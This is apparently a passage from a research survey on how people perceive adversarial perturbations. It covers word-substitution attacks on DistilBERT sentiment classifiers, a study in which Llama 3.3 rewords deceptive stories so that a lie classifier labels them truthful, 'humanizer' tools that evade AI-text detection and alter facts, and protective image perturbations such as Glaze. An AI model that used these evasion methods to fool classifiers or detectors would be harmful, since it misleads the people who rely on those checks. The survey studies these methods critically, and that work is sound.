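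This resembles the trade-off in Fazlija's image study, where the attacks that fooled the robust model most often were also the easiest to see. The evidence here is stronger because the same attack ran with and without the limits.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared nine word-substitution attacks on three copies of DistilBERT, a small language model. Each copy was trained to tell positive from negative reviews, one using IMDB film reviews, one using Rotten Tomatoes reviews and one using Yelp reviews of businesses. The attacks produced 25,283 altered texts that the models misclassified, and the researchers drew the questionnaire from about 3,000 of them. No text was longer than 50 words.

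Of the 378 participants, 178 answered advertisements on LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the other 200 came from Prolific and were paid £3 each. Across both groups, 136 were native English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency.

In the first part of the questionnaire, participants labelled each text positive or negative, said whether it followed grammar rules, rated its clarity and decided whether it was "written by a human" or "computer-altered". Anyone who chose "computer-altered" then marked the suspicious words. In the second part, participants were told how many changed words to pick out, and in the third they also saw the originals. Each participant saw one text from each attack across the study.

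| Measure | Altered texts | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly as positive or negative | 71.86% | 88.78% |
| Called "computer-altered" | 60.33% | 21.43% |
| Clarity (1–4) | 2.60 | 3.44 |
| Meaning of the original preserved (1–4) | 2.11 | – |
| Altered words found, number unknown | 45.28% | – |
| Altered words found, number known | 52.38% | – |

The second row gives

$$d' = z(0.6033) - z(0.2143) = 0.26 - (-0.79) = 1.05$$

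which is almost exactly the figure for Morris's judges. An unbiased reader with this sensitivity would classify about 70% of single texts correctly. That is well above chance, but it also means being wrong about three reviews in ten, even after learning that computers had altered some of them by replacing words.

Dyrmishi and colleagues write that participants would put 28.14% of altered texts in a different class from the original. But people also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, and some short reviews are hard to classify. The attacks therefore added about 17 percentage points of disagreement, which is a lot for changes that are supposed to preserve meaning.

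The average rating for meaning was 2.11, close to 2, which stood for "Somehow" on the questionnaire. A text can easily keep its label while losing much of its meaning, because the label only shows whether the reviewer was pleased. For example, a complaint about slow service could become a complaint about cold food and still count as negative.

Participants with professional English called 64.6% of the altered texts "computer-altered", compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for people with limited English. The researchers describe the professional group as more accurate, but these are only hit rates. Without each group's false alarm rate (how often it called unaltered texts "computer-altered"), it is unclear whether that group read more closely or was just more inclined to suspect a computer.

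### Finding the words that changed

Participants marked only about 27% of the changed words across all the altered texts (0.6033 × 0.4528). They called 60.33% of these texts "computer-altered" and marked words only in those, where they found 45.28% of the changed words, the figure in the table. The researchers conclude from that figure that people can detect almost half of the changed words, but it excludes the altered texts that participants missed.

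The study also doesn't report what share of the words people marked had been changed. This matters because someone who marked every word in a text would find all of the changed ones.

The second part of the questionnaire avoids this problem because participants had to choose exactly as many words as the attack had changed. Judging by the mix of texts in that part, the attacks had changed roughly 23% of the words on average, so random picking would find about 23% of the changed words. Participants found 52.38%. They clearly did better than chance, but the real margin is probably smaller than it looks, because an attack such as TextFooler never changes words like "the" and "and". A reader who ignored such words would beat 23% without noticing anything strange.

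People found about 52% of the changed words, regardless of how many words the attack had changed. Random picking would find a third of the changed words when an attack changes a third of the text, but only 5% when it changes 5%. People therefore did much better relative to guessing when there were few changes. It is easier to spot a single strange word in an otherwise normal sentence than to tell which words were changed in a thoroughly garbled one.

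### Which attacks keep the meaning?

The nine attacks fall into three groups. BAE, BERTAttack and CLARE propose new words with a language model that fills in blanks. FGA, IGA and PSO use evolutionary search, broadly similar to GeneticAttack. Kuleshov's attack, PWWS and TextFooler are greedy, making the change that looks best at each step.

| Attack | Labelled correctly | Called "computer-altered" | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
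|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |

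CLARE and BAE lose the original meaning. People labelled their texts correctly 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is probably because both use a model that fills in blanks, which picks words that fit the sentence whether or not they keep its meaning. In "the food was ___", "awful" fits as well as "delicious". The resulting text reads fairly naturally, and CLARE's texts were the second clearest of the nine, but it may mean the opposite of the original. Many of the victim model's "errors" on these texts may therefore be correct labels for the altered reviews.

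People labelled TextFooler's texts correctly almost as often as the originals, with no statistically significant difference, but they called 61.5% of them "computer-altered". TextFooler picks replacements from a table of word similarities. This usually keeps a positive word positive, but it is less reliable at finding a word that a reviewer would use.

Across the nine attacks, how well an attack keeps the label is almost unrelated to how suspicious its texts look (rank correlation of about 0.1). A researcher who checks only whether people still give the right label could therefore approve an attack that most readers would notice.

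FGA performs best overall, with the lowest suspicion, the highest clarity and a label that usually stays the same. Part of its advantage may come from making fewer changes, because FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, while the researchers included texts from the other seven attacks with up to 40% changed. But IGA still raised suspicion 59.1% of the time under the same limit, so the limit can't fully explain FGA's advantage. The figures for FGA and IGA are also the least precise, because they are based on about 100 and 90 judgements, compared with about 190 to 230 for each of the other attacks.

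### Unclear texts raise suspicion

Suspicion rises steeply as clarity falls. Participants rated each altered text for clarity just before deciding whether a computer had altered it.

| Clarity rating of the altered text | Called "computer-altered" |
|---|---|
| 1 (not clear) | 86.8% |
| 2 (barely clear) | 75.7% |
| 3 (almost clear) | 56.7% |
| 4 (very clear) | 25.5% |

When people found an altered text very clear, they suspected it only slightly more often than they suspected originals in general (21.43%). The fair comparison would be with originals also rated very clear, which people probably suspected even less often. Still, attackers seem to escape most suspicion when their changes leave the text very clear.

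Because the same person gave both answers, the table can't show that unclear writing causes suspicion. A reader who has already spotted a strange word may rate the text as less clear because of it. The nine attacks still mostly failed to produce clear texts. Their clarity averaged 2.60, between "barely clear" and "almost clear".

Readers found texts with more changed words less clear and more suspicious, but the number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether they gave the right label. Whether a review keeps its verdict can depend on which words are replaced rather than how many, since one badly chosen substitute can reverse it.

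### Does bad grammar make readers suspicious?

Dyrmishi and colleagues report, with some surprise, that grammar errors do not make readers suspicious. According to their tables, people called 44.6% of the altered texts with perceived grammar errors "computer-altered", compared with 73.0% of those without. Taken literally, this means bad grammar makes a text look more human.

A simpler explanation is that the researchers accidentally reversed the answers. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that the grammar was fine, but in the tables "yes" means that the text has errors. If so, people suspected 44.6% of the texts whose grammar they thought was fine and 73.0% of those whose grammar they thought was bad, which is what most people would expect.

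Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. In the third part of the questionnaire, people saw each altered text next to its original and said whether the attack had introduced grammar errors. The wording of that question makes it clear what "yes" means.

| Attack | Texts with errors, according to the first part | Texts with added errors, according to the third part |
|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 53.8% (highest of nine) | 16.4% (lowest) |
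| BERTAttack | 23.7% (lowest of nine) | 55.4% (highest) |

Across all nine attacks, the rank correlation between the reported share of ungrammatical texts and the errors added is −0.8, and the attack that adds the fewest errors has the highest share of ungrammatical texts. These results would make sense if the first column actually showed the share of texts with good grammar. The paper also reports that people found fewer errors in texts with more changed words, while LanguageTool found more. Reversing people's answers would resolve that contradiction too.

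The researchers instead suggest that people's idea of a grammar mistake differs from a grammar checker's. They also warn against comparing the two parts of the questionnaire, which used different texts and settings. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why the ranking of the attacks reverses. The printed questionnaire may also misstate what participants saw.

The slides for Dyrmishi and colleagues' conference talk repeat the 44.6% and 73.0%. The participants' answers are public in Dyrmishi's (2023) data set, *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z*, so a recount could show whether these figures are correct. Until someone does one, the finding that grammar doesn't affect suspicion is too doubtful to rely on.

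The doubtful question doesn't affect the comparison with an automatic checker. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people who saw the originals said that the attack had added errors to 40.6%. The checker counted any error in the text and the people counted only added ones, so the gap would probably be wider if both had counted the same thing.

The checker didn't necessarily miss all of those errors, because readers' idea of a grammar error may differ from the rules the software applies. "Gargantuan character interaction" breaks no rule of grammar, but a reader who sees it next to "Great character interaction" may well report a grammar error because the new version sounds wrong.

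Morris and colleagues prefer automatic checks to human judges because grammar follows rules, while Dyrmishi's group argue that software can't replace human judges. Dyrmishi's group have the better case for predicting what readers will notice. Every text from Morris's stricter attack had passed the grammar checker LanguageTool, yet people still picked out the altered texts more often than chance.

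### Degrees of suspicion and misspelled words

Both of these studies asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each text. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) instead asked people to rate how suspicious they found sentences produced by four widely used attacks. They also examined how the ratings relate to people's ability to detect machine-made changes, and trained a model to predict them.

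Unlike synonym swaps, attacks on individual characters misspell an important word so that the model no longer recognises it, in the hope that a person will still read it correctly. In an example from slides by Dyrmishi and colleagues, "An imaginative comedy/thriller" becomes "Ann imagunatove comedy/Thrillir". Readers would notice these changes, but most could probably still tell what the writer meant. Other attacks change the typography, for instance by replacing letters with symbols that look like them.

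Morris and colleagues suggest that a few misspellings might not arouse suspicion, since people make typing mistakes too. Dyrmishi and colleagues left misspelling attacks out of their study because people notice them easily and a spelling checker can often undo them. Neither group tested how well people can read misspelled text. The attacks that Dyrmishi's group surveyed include DeepWordBug, a character-based method whose developers had run no human evaluation.

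### Short reviews and heavy edits

Dyrmishi's participants saw more heavily altered texts than these attacks would usually produce. The researchers wanted to study the effect of the number of changes, so they sampled texts with anywhere from under 5% to 40% of the words changed. In about 63% of the judgements in the first part, the attack had changed more than a fifth of the words. TextFooler changed 18.9% of the words on average when Morris and colleagues ran it on Rotten Tomatoes sentences.

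Suspicion rises with the number of changes, so the 60.33% may be somewhat too high for typical output. It is probably close, though, because Morris's judges, who saw a random selection of TextFooler's successful attacks, distinguished altered texts from originals about as well as Dyrmishi's participants did.

The 50-word limit matters more. Meng and Wattenhofer found a smaller rise in suspicion for long film reviews, where their attack replaced about 3% of the words. A reader skimming a page may well miss eight unusual words, but neither of the larger studies tested this. Both also asked people to look for signs of a computer's work.

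All of these studies used English texts, and apart from Wang's passages and Meng's news items, the texts were reviews. Amateur reviews already contain slang and careless phrasing, so a strange word is harder to notice in them than in a contract or a newspaper report. Results may also differ in languages where word endings carry more of the grammar, because a replacement that fits the meaning would more often have the wrong ending.

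The nine attacks in Dyrmishi's study date from 2018 to 2021. Their replacement words come from tables of similar words or from early language models that fill in one blank at a time. A current language model can rewrite a whole sentence so that the new words fit together, and should make fewer mistakes like "a grates" or "to knew". If readers notice most altered texts because the writing is unclear, fluent rewrites should be much harder to spot.

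## How do readers judge text that people or AI tools have rewritten?

Most readers can't reliably tell AI-written text from human-written text, but some people who regularly edit AI-generated writing do it very well, even after a model has reworded the text. Fluent rewriting can also distort the content with no visible sign. In an audit of 11 commercial rewriting tools, every tool altered a number, name or quotation in at least a third of the texts that contained one.

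Unlike a word swap, a rewrite can replace the whole sentence. The restaurant review "The soup was superb and the waiter friendly" might become:

> We loved the food, and the staff couldn't have been nicer.

This version reads naturally and is still clearly positive, but it leaves out the soup and refers to the whole staff instead of one waiter. Someone who sees only this version has no odd wording to suggest that anything is missing. Rewriting can shift emphasis and opinion in the same way, even when the task is small. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), language models asked to correct the grammar of essays also changed some of the claims in them.

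### People who swap words by hand

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tests whether people choose better substitute words than algorithms do. In the study, 43 Mechanical Turk workers tried to fool a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They could replace words but not add or delete any. After each change they saw how the model's output had changed, and colours marked the words that influenced it most. They fooled the model with 86% of the reviews in a practice round with no rules about meaning, and with 48.8% of 170 reviews when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar.

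The researchers ran four algorithms on the same 170 reviews. They recruited 120 people to rate the sentiment of the resulting texts from 1 to 5 and another 120 to rate how natural the texts sounded. Each text received between three and four ratings on average. The last column of the table covers only the versions that fooled the model and kept the original sentiment.

| Who chose the words | Fooled the model | Kept the sentiment, among versions that fooled it | Loss of naturalness, in points |
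|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 |
| GeneticAttack (faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 |

People were worse than all four algorithms at keeping the sentiment. Their rewrites both fooled the model and kept the sentiment in roughly 28% of the reviews (0.488 × 0.58), compared with about 92% for TextFooler. Both figures are approximate because the researchers left out texts whose average rating was exactly in the middle of the scale.

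The likely reason is that the workers got constant feedback on how the model responded but none on whether they had kept the meaning. The easiest way to make a model call a negative review positive is to make the review more positive, and after ten failed attempts that must have been tempting. The main task also took the workers nearly two hours on average, although the researchers had expected the whole session to take less than one.

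The human versions did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any algorithm, so the study provides no evidence that people are better at finding natural-sounding substitutions. But only about 50 human versions had fooled the model and kept their sentiment, and the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Reworded memories and inventions

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) let people rewrite the whole text. They say the film-review study showed that human changes stay valid more often than automated ones, but that study's sentiment ratings show the opposite.

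The study used short personal stories. Some people truthfully described something they remembered, while others made up a story from a summary of someone else's memory. A classifier trained to tell the truthful stories from the deceptive ones was 78% accurate. The researchers asked 330 people and Llama 3.3, a freely available language model, to reword a story until its classification changed, in at most ten attempts. The new version had to keep the meaning, sound natural and stay within 20 words of the original length.

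Llama made 90.6% of the deceptive stories pass as truthful, but only 4.2% of the truthful ones pass as deceptive. People succeeded with about 52% to 53% of each kind.

To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, the researchers recruited another 349 people. Each person saw ten stories, each with a three-sentence summary of the original, and rated from 1 to 5 how realistically the story followed from the summary. The stories included originals, human rewrites and Llama rewrites. About three people rated each story.

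| | Originals | Human rewrites | Llama's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | – | 330 | 330 |
| Removed before the rating | – | 37 (writer failed attention checks) | 52 (at least one version too short) |
| Mean rating | 3.56 | 3.15 | 3.66 |
| Removed because of the ratings | – | 70 | 0 |
| Left for the main analysis | – | 223 | 278 |

The raters found the human rewrites clearly less realistic than the originals. Llama's rewrites scored slightly higher than the originals, though the difference could be due to chance.

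The ratings don't establish that Llama preserved the meaning better, because the raters never saw the original next to a rewrite. A detail that was missing from the summary could disappear without lowering the score. Pfründer and colleagues print two first attempts at a story about breakfast with a niece. The human version keeps the nine o'clock pick-up and the decision to forget about dieting, but it has a lower-case "i" and an overlong sentence. Llama's version is tidy, but it leaves out both details and adds a closing remark about making memories. A rater who responds to polish would probably prefer Llama's version, even though the human version preserves more of the story.

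Llama's rewrites were also much denser, though raters evidently did not find this unrealistic. They combined short sentences into long ones and scored seven to nine school grades above the originals on a standard readability formula, compared with two to four for the human rewrites.

The exclusions also affect the comparison. The interface stopped people from submitting a version that was too short. Llama could cut too much, but the researchers discarded the whole attempt when it did, so raters never saw the cases in which Llama had dropped the most text.

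The researchers removed the lowest-rated human rewrites one at a time until the Bayes factor for a difference from the originals fell below 10. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none. A value just below 10 still favours a difference, so the 223 remaining human rewrites are probably still a little less faithful than the originals, at least by this measure.

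None of the raters judged whether a story sounded true or whether someone had tampered with it. The experiment shows that a language model can reword lies so that one classifier labels them truthful while the stories stay plausible. It did not test whether people would believe the reworded lies more readily, which the researchers suggest for future work.

The researchers also tested a prompt that asked Llama only to paraphrase the stories and did not mention deception. After a single rewrite, the classifier labelled 35.4% of the deceptive stories truthful. Some of these labels might have changed anyway, because the researchers had picked stories on which the classifier was unusually confident. Still, a paraphrase can apparently act as an adversarial perturbation without anyone intending it.

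### Five readers who recognise AI-written articles

Rewriting tools are often sold as "humanizers" that make AI-generated text sound as if a person wrote it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested whether readers still recognise such text, using five rounds of 60 articles each. Half of the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half to match them in topic and length. Readers saw the articles one at a time without their titles. They judged whether each was AI-generated, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and explained their reasons in a paragraph.

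Five people took part at first. Four of them never used language models or did not use them for writing. They labeled 57% of the AI-written articles and about 52% of the human-written ones as AI-generated. That is close to guessing (d′ of about 0.1), yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. The fifth person, who edited AI-generated text every day, got nearly everything right.

To find more people like the fifth, the researchers recruited ten people with a background in writing or editing who often used language models, and gave them five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those then scored 90% or more on the full set of 60. These four and the original editor became the "experts" for the remaining rounds.

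The results apply to readers whom the researchers chose for their skill. Only five of the 11 people who frequently used ChatGPT for writing qualified, although the paper's title suggests that such use makes people good at this. The first-round scores are somewhat inflated because the experts had qualified by doing well on the same 60 articles. The later rounds are a fair test because they used new articles.

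The table gives averages over the five experts.

| Round | Model that wrote the articles | Further treatment | AI-written articles caught | Human articles wrongly called AI | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | None | 92.7% | 3.3% | 60 of 60 |
| 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 94.0% | 10.0% | 60 of 60 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | Reworded sentence by sentence | 94.7% | 4.0% | 60 of 60 |
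| 4 | o1-Pro | None | 79.3% | 3.3% | 59 of 60 |
| 5 | o1-Pro | Humanized | 74.0% | 7.3% | 60 of 60 |

The third round tests rewriting most directly, because GPT-4o wrote the articles and then paraphrased them. The paraphrasing made no visible difference to the experts. They mentioned typical AI vocabulary more often, in 88% of their explanations compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o's unparaphrased articles.

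For the last round, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they relied on, then told o1-Pro to write articles that avoided those clues. These articles were therefore humanized as they were written, rather than rewritten from an earlier draft.

### What the majority vote hides

In the humanized round, one of the five experts called all 30 AI-written articles human. The same expert had caught at least 87% of the AI-written articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% when o1-Pro wrote them without humanizing. Russell and colleagues attribute the failure to the expert's habit of taking contractions, slang and words like "just", which o1-Pro used often, as signs of a human writer.

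With one vote always wrong, the majority could be right about an AI-written article only if at least three of the other four readers were. One of the four made no mistakes, and the others missed two, three and four articles. The majority was right every time, so no two of them can have missed the same article. If their misses had fallen at random, there would have been no overlap only about 37% of the time. The perfect score was therefore partly luck, and a majority vote of five equally good readers would typically get about one of the 30 articles wrong.

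Among the four readers who did not fail, humanizing lowered the average share of AI-written articles caught only from 95% to 92.5%. It had a larger effect on their judgments of human-written articles, 8% of which they wrongly called AI-generated, up from 4% in the round before. Most of the increase came from one reader, whose false alarm rate rose from 7% to 23%. In a study by Fazlija and colleagues, people who rated subtly altered photographs also became more suspicious of genuine ones. The experts reading the articles were also less confident in the humanized round, where they gave 15.1% of their verdicts the lowest confidence rating.

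The experts noticed different things. Across all rounds, they cited vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure, such as a habit of listing exactly three items, in 36%. They cited grammar and punctuation in about a quarter, and a lack of originality in nearly as many. One expert looked for invented people, and almost two-thirds of GPT-4o's articles featured someone called Emily or Sarah. Another checked whether quotations sounded like speech. This variety helps explain why the group did better than most of its members.

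The four inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but took any unusual or elaborate word as a sign of AI. They expected human writers to make fewer grammar mistakes than a model, but human writers make more. They also associated neutral writing with AI, so they labeled many ordinary news articles as AI-generated. The only AI articles these readers saw were GPT-4o's unaltered ones, so the study can't show whether humanizing would have affected them. They could barely tell AI articles from human ones even without humanizing (d′ of 0.1), so it could hardly have reduced their ability further.

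### Evidence from 2026

Russell's group tested only models from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. The nearest equivalent is a small test in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026). One informed reader blindly judged 120 introductions to research papers, some of them written by Claude. The reader got 108 right, mistaking six human introductions for AI and six AI introductions for human. This suggests that a skilled reader can still do well, but the test had only one reader, and nobody had tried to humanize the text.

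Ordinary readers are still poor at telling AI-written text from human-written text. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), *Can Humans Tell?*, 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements of news articles written by people and by six language models, and their ratings of the human and AI articles did not differ significantly. A large difference would probably have shown up in that many judgements. Participants who reported more expertise were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35.

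Knowing a subject well does not seem to be enough to recognise AI-generated text about it, though. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists several studies in which professionals, including running coaches, surgeons and psychologists, failed to recognise AI-generated text from their own field. Most of these studies were very small. Two had eight reviewers each, and studies of that size would often miss a real ability to tell the texts apart. Russell's experts, by contrast, knew how language models write.

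In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model reworded questions that real people had typed into chatbots, and seven participants saw each reworded question beside a real one. They often picked the reworded one as the human original. The texts were short, so readers had little evidence to judge by.

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and warned half of them that software would check the result for AI. In 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. Tabach treats this as clear evidence that the warning had an effect, but his test counts every comparison as independent even though they all draw on the same 21 writers. One or two writers with an especially personal style could have produced the whole difference.

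### Garbled text and changed facts

Rewriting may make a text less useful even to readers who never wonder who wrote it. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) examined the output of 19 paraphrasing and humanizing tools and sorted the tools into three groups by quality. The worst tools inserted meaningless phrases, stray question marks and references to publications that don't exist. All three researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

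They also had GPT-4o compare passages before and after rewriting and choose the more fluent version. It chose the rewritten version 26% of the time for the best group of tools, 15% for the middle group and 3% for the worst. If rewriting made no difference to fluency, the figure would be around 50%. No human readers were involved, and a language model may be biased towards prose written by language models. The examples make the low figure for the worst group plausible.

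Readers spot bad prose more easily than wrong facts. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked the output of 11 commercial humanizers on the same AI-written essays, emails, blog posts and news articles. Their program listed the numbers and dates, the names of people and organisations, and the phrases in quotation marks in each source text, then looked for them in the rewritten version. Twenty of the 33 source texts contained at least one such item. The program counted an item as altered if the tool had changed it or left it out.

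| | Range across the 11 tools | All tools together |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with at least one altered item | 35% to 65% | 48% |
| Numbers and dates altered | 2 to 13 of 56 | 12% |
| Names altered | 0 to 8 of 23 | 14% |
| Quoted phrases altered | 11 to 15 of 15 | 90% |

The figure for quotations overstates the problem, because only six of the 15 quoted phrases were statements by named people. The rest included sample sentences for asking a manager for a promotion, which a tool can reword without making anything false. When the researchers counted only numbers and names, the share of texts with an alteration ranged from 11% to 58% across the 11 tools and was at least 20% for ten of them.

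Public rankings of these tools miss such changes because they measure meaning with a similarity score. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score compares the two lists, commonly by the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here u is the list for the source and v the list for the rewritten text. Suppose, as a simplification, that the list for an article were the average of the lists for its words. If a tool changed "$1.9 million" to "$1.6 million" in a 300-word article, it would replace about one part in 300 of the average, and the new part would be similar to the old one because the two figures occur in much the same contexts. The score would stay close to 1, although the article would now be wrong. Real embeddings are more complicated than an average, but they also represent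 the general meaning of a text better than its details. Wang, Zhu and Chen argue this point but do not compare the similarity scores with the errors they found, so they do not test it.

The program that flags altered facts also makes mistakes. Another AI system checked a sample of its results and agreed with 26 of the 31 alterations the program had flagged. Two of the five disputed cases were exact conversions, such as "two decades" to "twenty years", which hardly matter to a reader. The program also misses some real changes. One tool changed advice to rest two to three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, and the program missed this because a "2" appeared elsewhere in the text. No person checked the results, and nobody tested whether readers would notice the altered facts or act on them.

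The kind of text and the tool make a large difference. The researchers also ran an open humanizing model on passages from US government agencies, which are full of figures and names. It kept at least 97% of the numbers and 98% of the names, but it reworded 12 to 14 of the 18 quoted phrases despite instructions to leave quotations unchanged. Thirteen of the 18 were statements by named people, and a reader can't tell that a person's words have changed without looking up the original.

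## How do perturbations affect viewers of artworks and AI-generated images?

Some people perturb their own pictures to stop image generators from learning their art style or face. These perturbations can affect how viewers see both the posted pictures and images from a generator trained on them. Most artists in a large survey were willing to post slightly altered artworks, and viewers who compared faintly altered portraits with the originals usually failed to pick out the altered one. The alterations made generated imitations look worse, but simple processing of the protected pictures removed most of that effect.

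### How a protective perturbation works

Someone can make a text-to-image generator imitate an artist by downloading about 20 of the artist's works and fine-tuning the generator (continuing its training) on them. The generator can then draw a shoe or a castle in the artist's style. Fine-tuning on a few photographs of a person likewise lets it put that person's face into invented scenes.

Protective perturbations aim to spoil this training. The artist or the person in the photograph takes the attacker's role, and the imitator's generator is the victim model. One widely used tool is Glaze, which Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, designed together with professional artists. It works in three steps:

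1. It picks a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own, for example an oil painting by Van Gogh.
2. An image generator redraws the artwork in that style but keeps the subject and layout.
3. Glaze changes the original artwork slightly, so that a generator processes it as if it looked more like the redrawn version.

The third step searches for the change δ that makes this sum small:

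$$\lVert \Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(\Omega(x,T)) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max(\text{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\, x) - p,\; 0)$$

Here x is the original artwork, Ω(x, T) is the version redrawn in the target style T, and Φ turns a picture into the list of numbers that the generator works with. The first term shrinks as the altered artwork's numbers approach those of the redrawn version. The second term is a penalty, weighted by α, that applies once the visible change exceeds a limit p. This change is measured with LPIPS, a computed estimate of how different two pictures look to people, so a limit of 0.05 does not correspond to a fixed change in pixel values on the 0–255 scale.

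The redrawn version shows the same subject as the original and differs mainly in style, so the perturbation mostly targets style. A generator trained on many perturbed pictures should associate the artist's name with a blend of the two styles.

### Would artists post the altered version?

Shan's team surveyed 1,156 artists, first asking for their views on AI imitation. The researchers then showed each artist three randomly chosen pairs of an original artwork and its altered version, and asked whether they would be willing to post the altered version on their own website instead of the original. At p = 0.03, 94.3% were willing or very willing, and at p = 0.05 just over 92% were. At p = 0.2, where the researchers describe the change as clearly visible, 32.8% were willing.

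The survey asked artists what they would post, so their answers depended on how much they feared imitation as well as on how much the changes bothered them. The researchers nevertheless present the 92% as the share of artists who find the changes too small to disrupt the value of their art. A third accepted clearly visible changes, which shows how much the fear of imitation can matter. One artist wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection." Many already posted their work with watermarks or at low resolution.

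These artists had strong reasons to tolerate the perturbations. The researchers recruited them through artists' professional networks, and 97% expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security. A customer browsing a portfolio gains nothing from the protection and might be less tolerant. The researchers surveyed only artists and a few other members of the art community, so their results don't show how customers would react.

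Artists also compared four generated imitations with four real works by the imitated artist and rated how well the protection worked on a five-point scale. When the generator had learned from unprotected art, only 4.6% of ratings called the protection successful. That share rose to 93.3% at p = 0.05 and 96.1% at p = 0.2. Quadrupling the limit thus raised the share by less than three percentage points, while the share of artists willing to post the protected art fell by about 60 points.

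Shan and colleagues note that artists also considered the protection successful when the imitation was poor in quality. The 93.3% therefore includes both imitations in the wrong style and bad-looking imitations in the right style.

### Can viewers see the change to a portrait?

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, tested visibility more directly, using photographs of faces. Their method attacks a part of the generator that links a prompt's words to the picture's content. At each of three pixel budgets, 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs of portraits, with each photograph shown beside its altered version. They could answer that the first picture was altered, that the second was, or that both were the same.

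| Budget | Altered portrait correctly identified |
|---|---|
| 16/255 | 88.3% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 35.0% |

Viewers' 35% score does not establish that portraits altered at 4/255 are indistinguishable from the originals. The researchers conclude that they are, because 35% is close to the one in three expected from choosing randomly among three answers. But every pair contained an altered picture, so a viewer who saw no difference and said so would score 0%, as in Dutta and Zhang's test of adversarial patches.

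The study does not report what people answered in the other 65% of cases, so it is unclear whether they could see the change. The invented examples in the table all give a score of 35%.

| Picked the altered portrait | Picked the original | Said "both are the same" | Share correct when they picked a portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 30% | 50% |
| 35% | 15% | 50% | 70% |
| 35% | 0% | 65% | 100% |

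People who answered as in the top row could not tell the altered portraits from the originals. Those who answered as in the bottom row saw the change in a third of the pairs and never mistook an original for an altered portrait.

Xu's team also report a score of −0.39 at this budget and take it as confirmation of indistinguishability, but it adds no new evidence because it is the same 35% converted to a z-score (z(0.35) = −0.39). In an ordinary choice between two pictures, a negative score would mean that people usually picked the original as the altered one. Here it can arise because "both are the same" counted as a mistake. To support the claim of indistinguishability, the researchers would need to drop that answer or include some identical pairs, and then run an equivalence test like the one Fazlija's group used.

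The changes at 4/255 probably matter little in everyday use, though. Even with the original beside it, people failed to identify the altered portrait about two times out of three, and someone scrolling past it online would have nothing to compare it with. The result at 8/255 is less reassuring, because people identified the altered portrait six times out of ten, and some tools for protecting artworks allow changes that large. But faces have large areas of smooth skin, and the same change may be harder to see in a heavily textured painting.

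### Do the imitations look worse?

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge quality and style separately. They tested Glaze and two other tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Like Glaze, Mist changes how the generator represents a picture. Anti-DreamBooth interferes with how the generator learns to remove noise from pictures.

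The researchers fine-tuned a generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on 18 works by each of ten artists, five historical (such as Edvard Munch) and five contemporary. For each artist, they generated pictures from ten prompts, including "a golden apple" and "a castle in the jungle". They then paired each picture from a generator trained on protected art with one from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected art.

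Five Mechanical Turk workers compared each pair of imitations, one made from protected art and one from unprotected art, while they could see samples of the artist's real work. They chose which image had higher quality and, ignoring quality, which better fitted the artist's style. A score of 50% means the imitation from protected art did as well as the other, and a score near 0% means it almost always lost.

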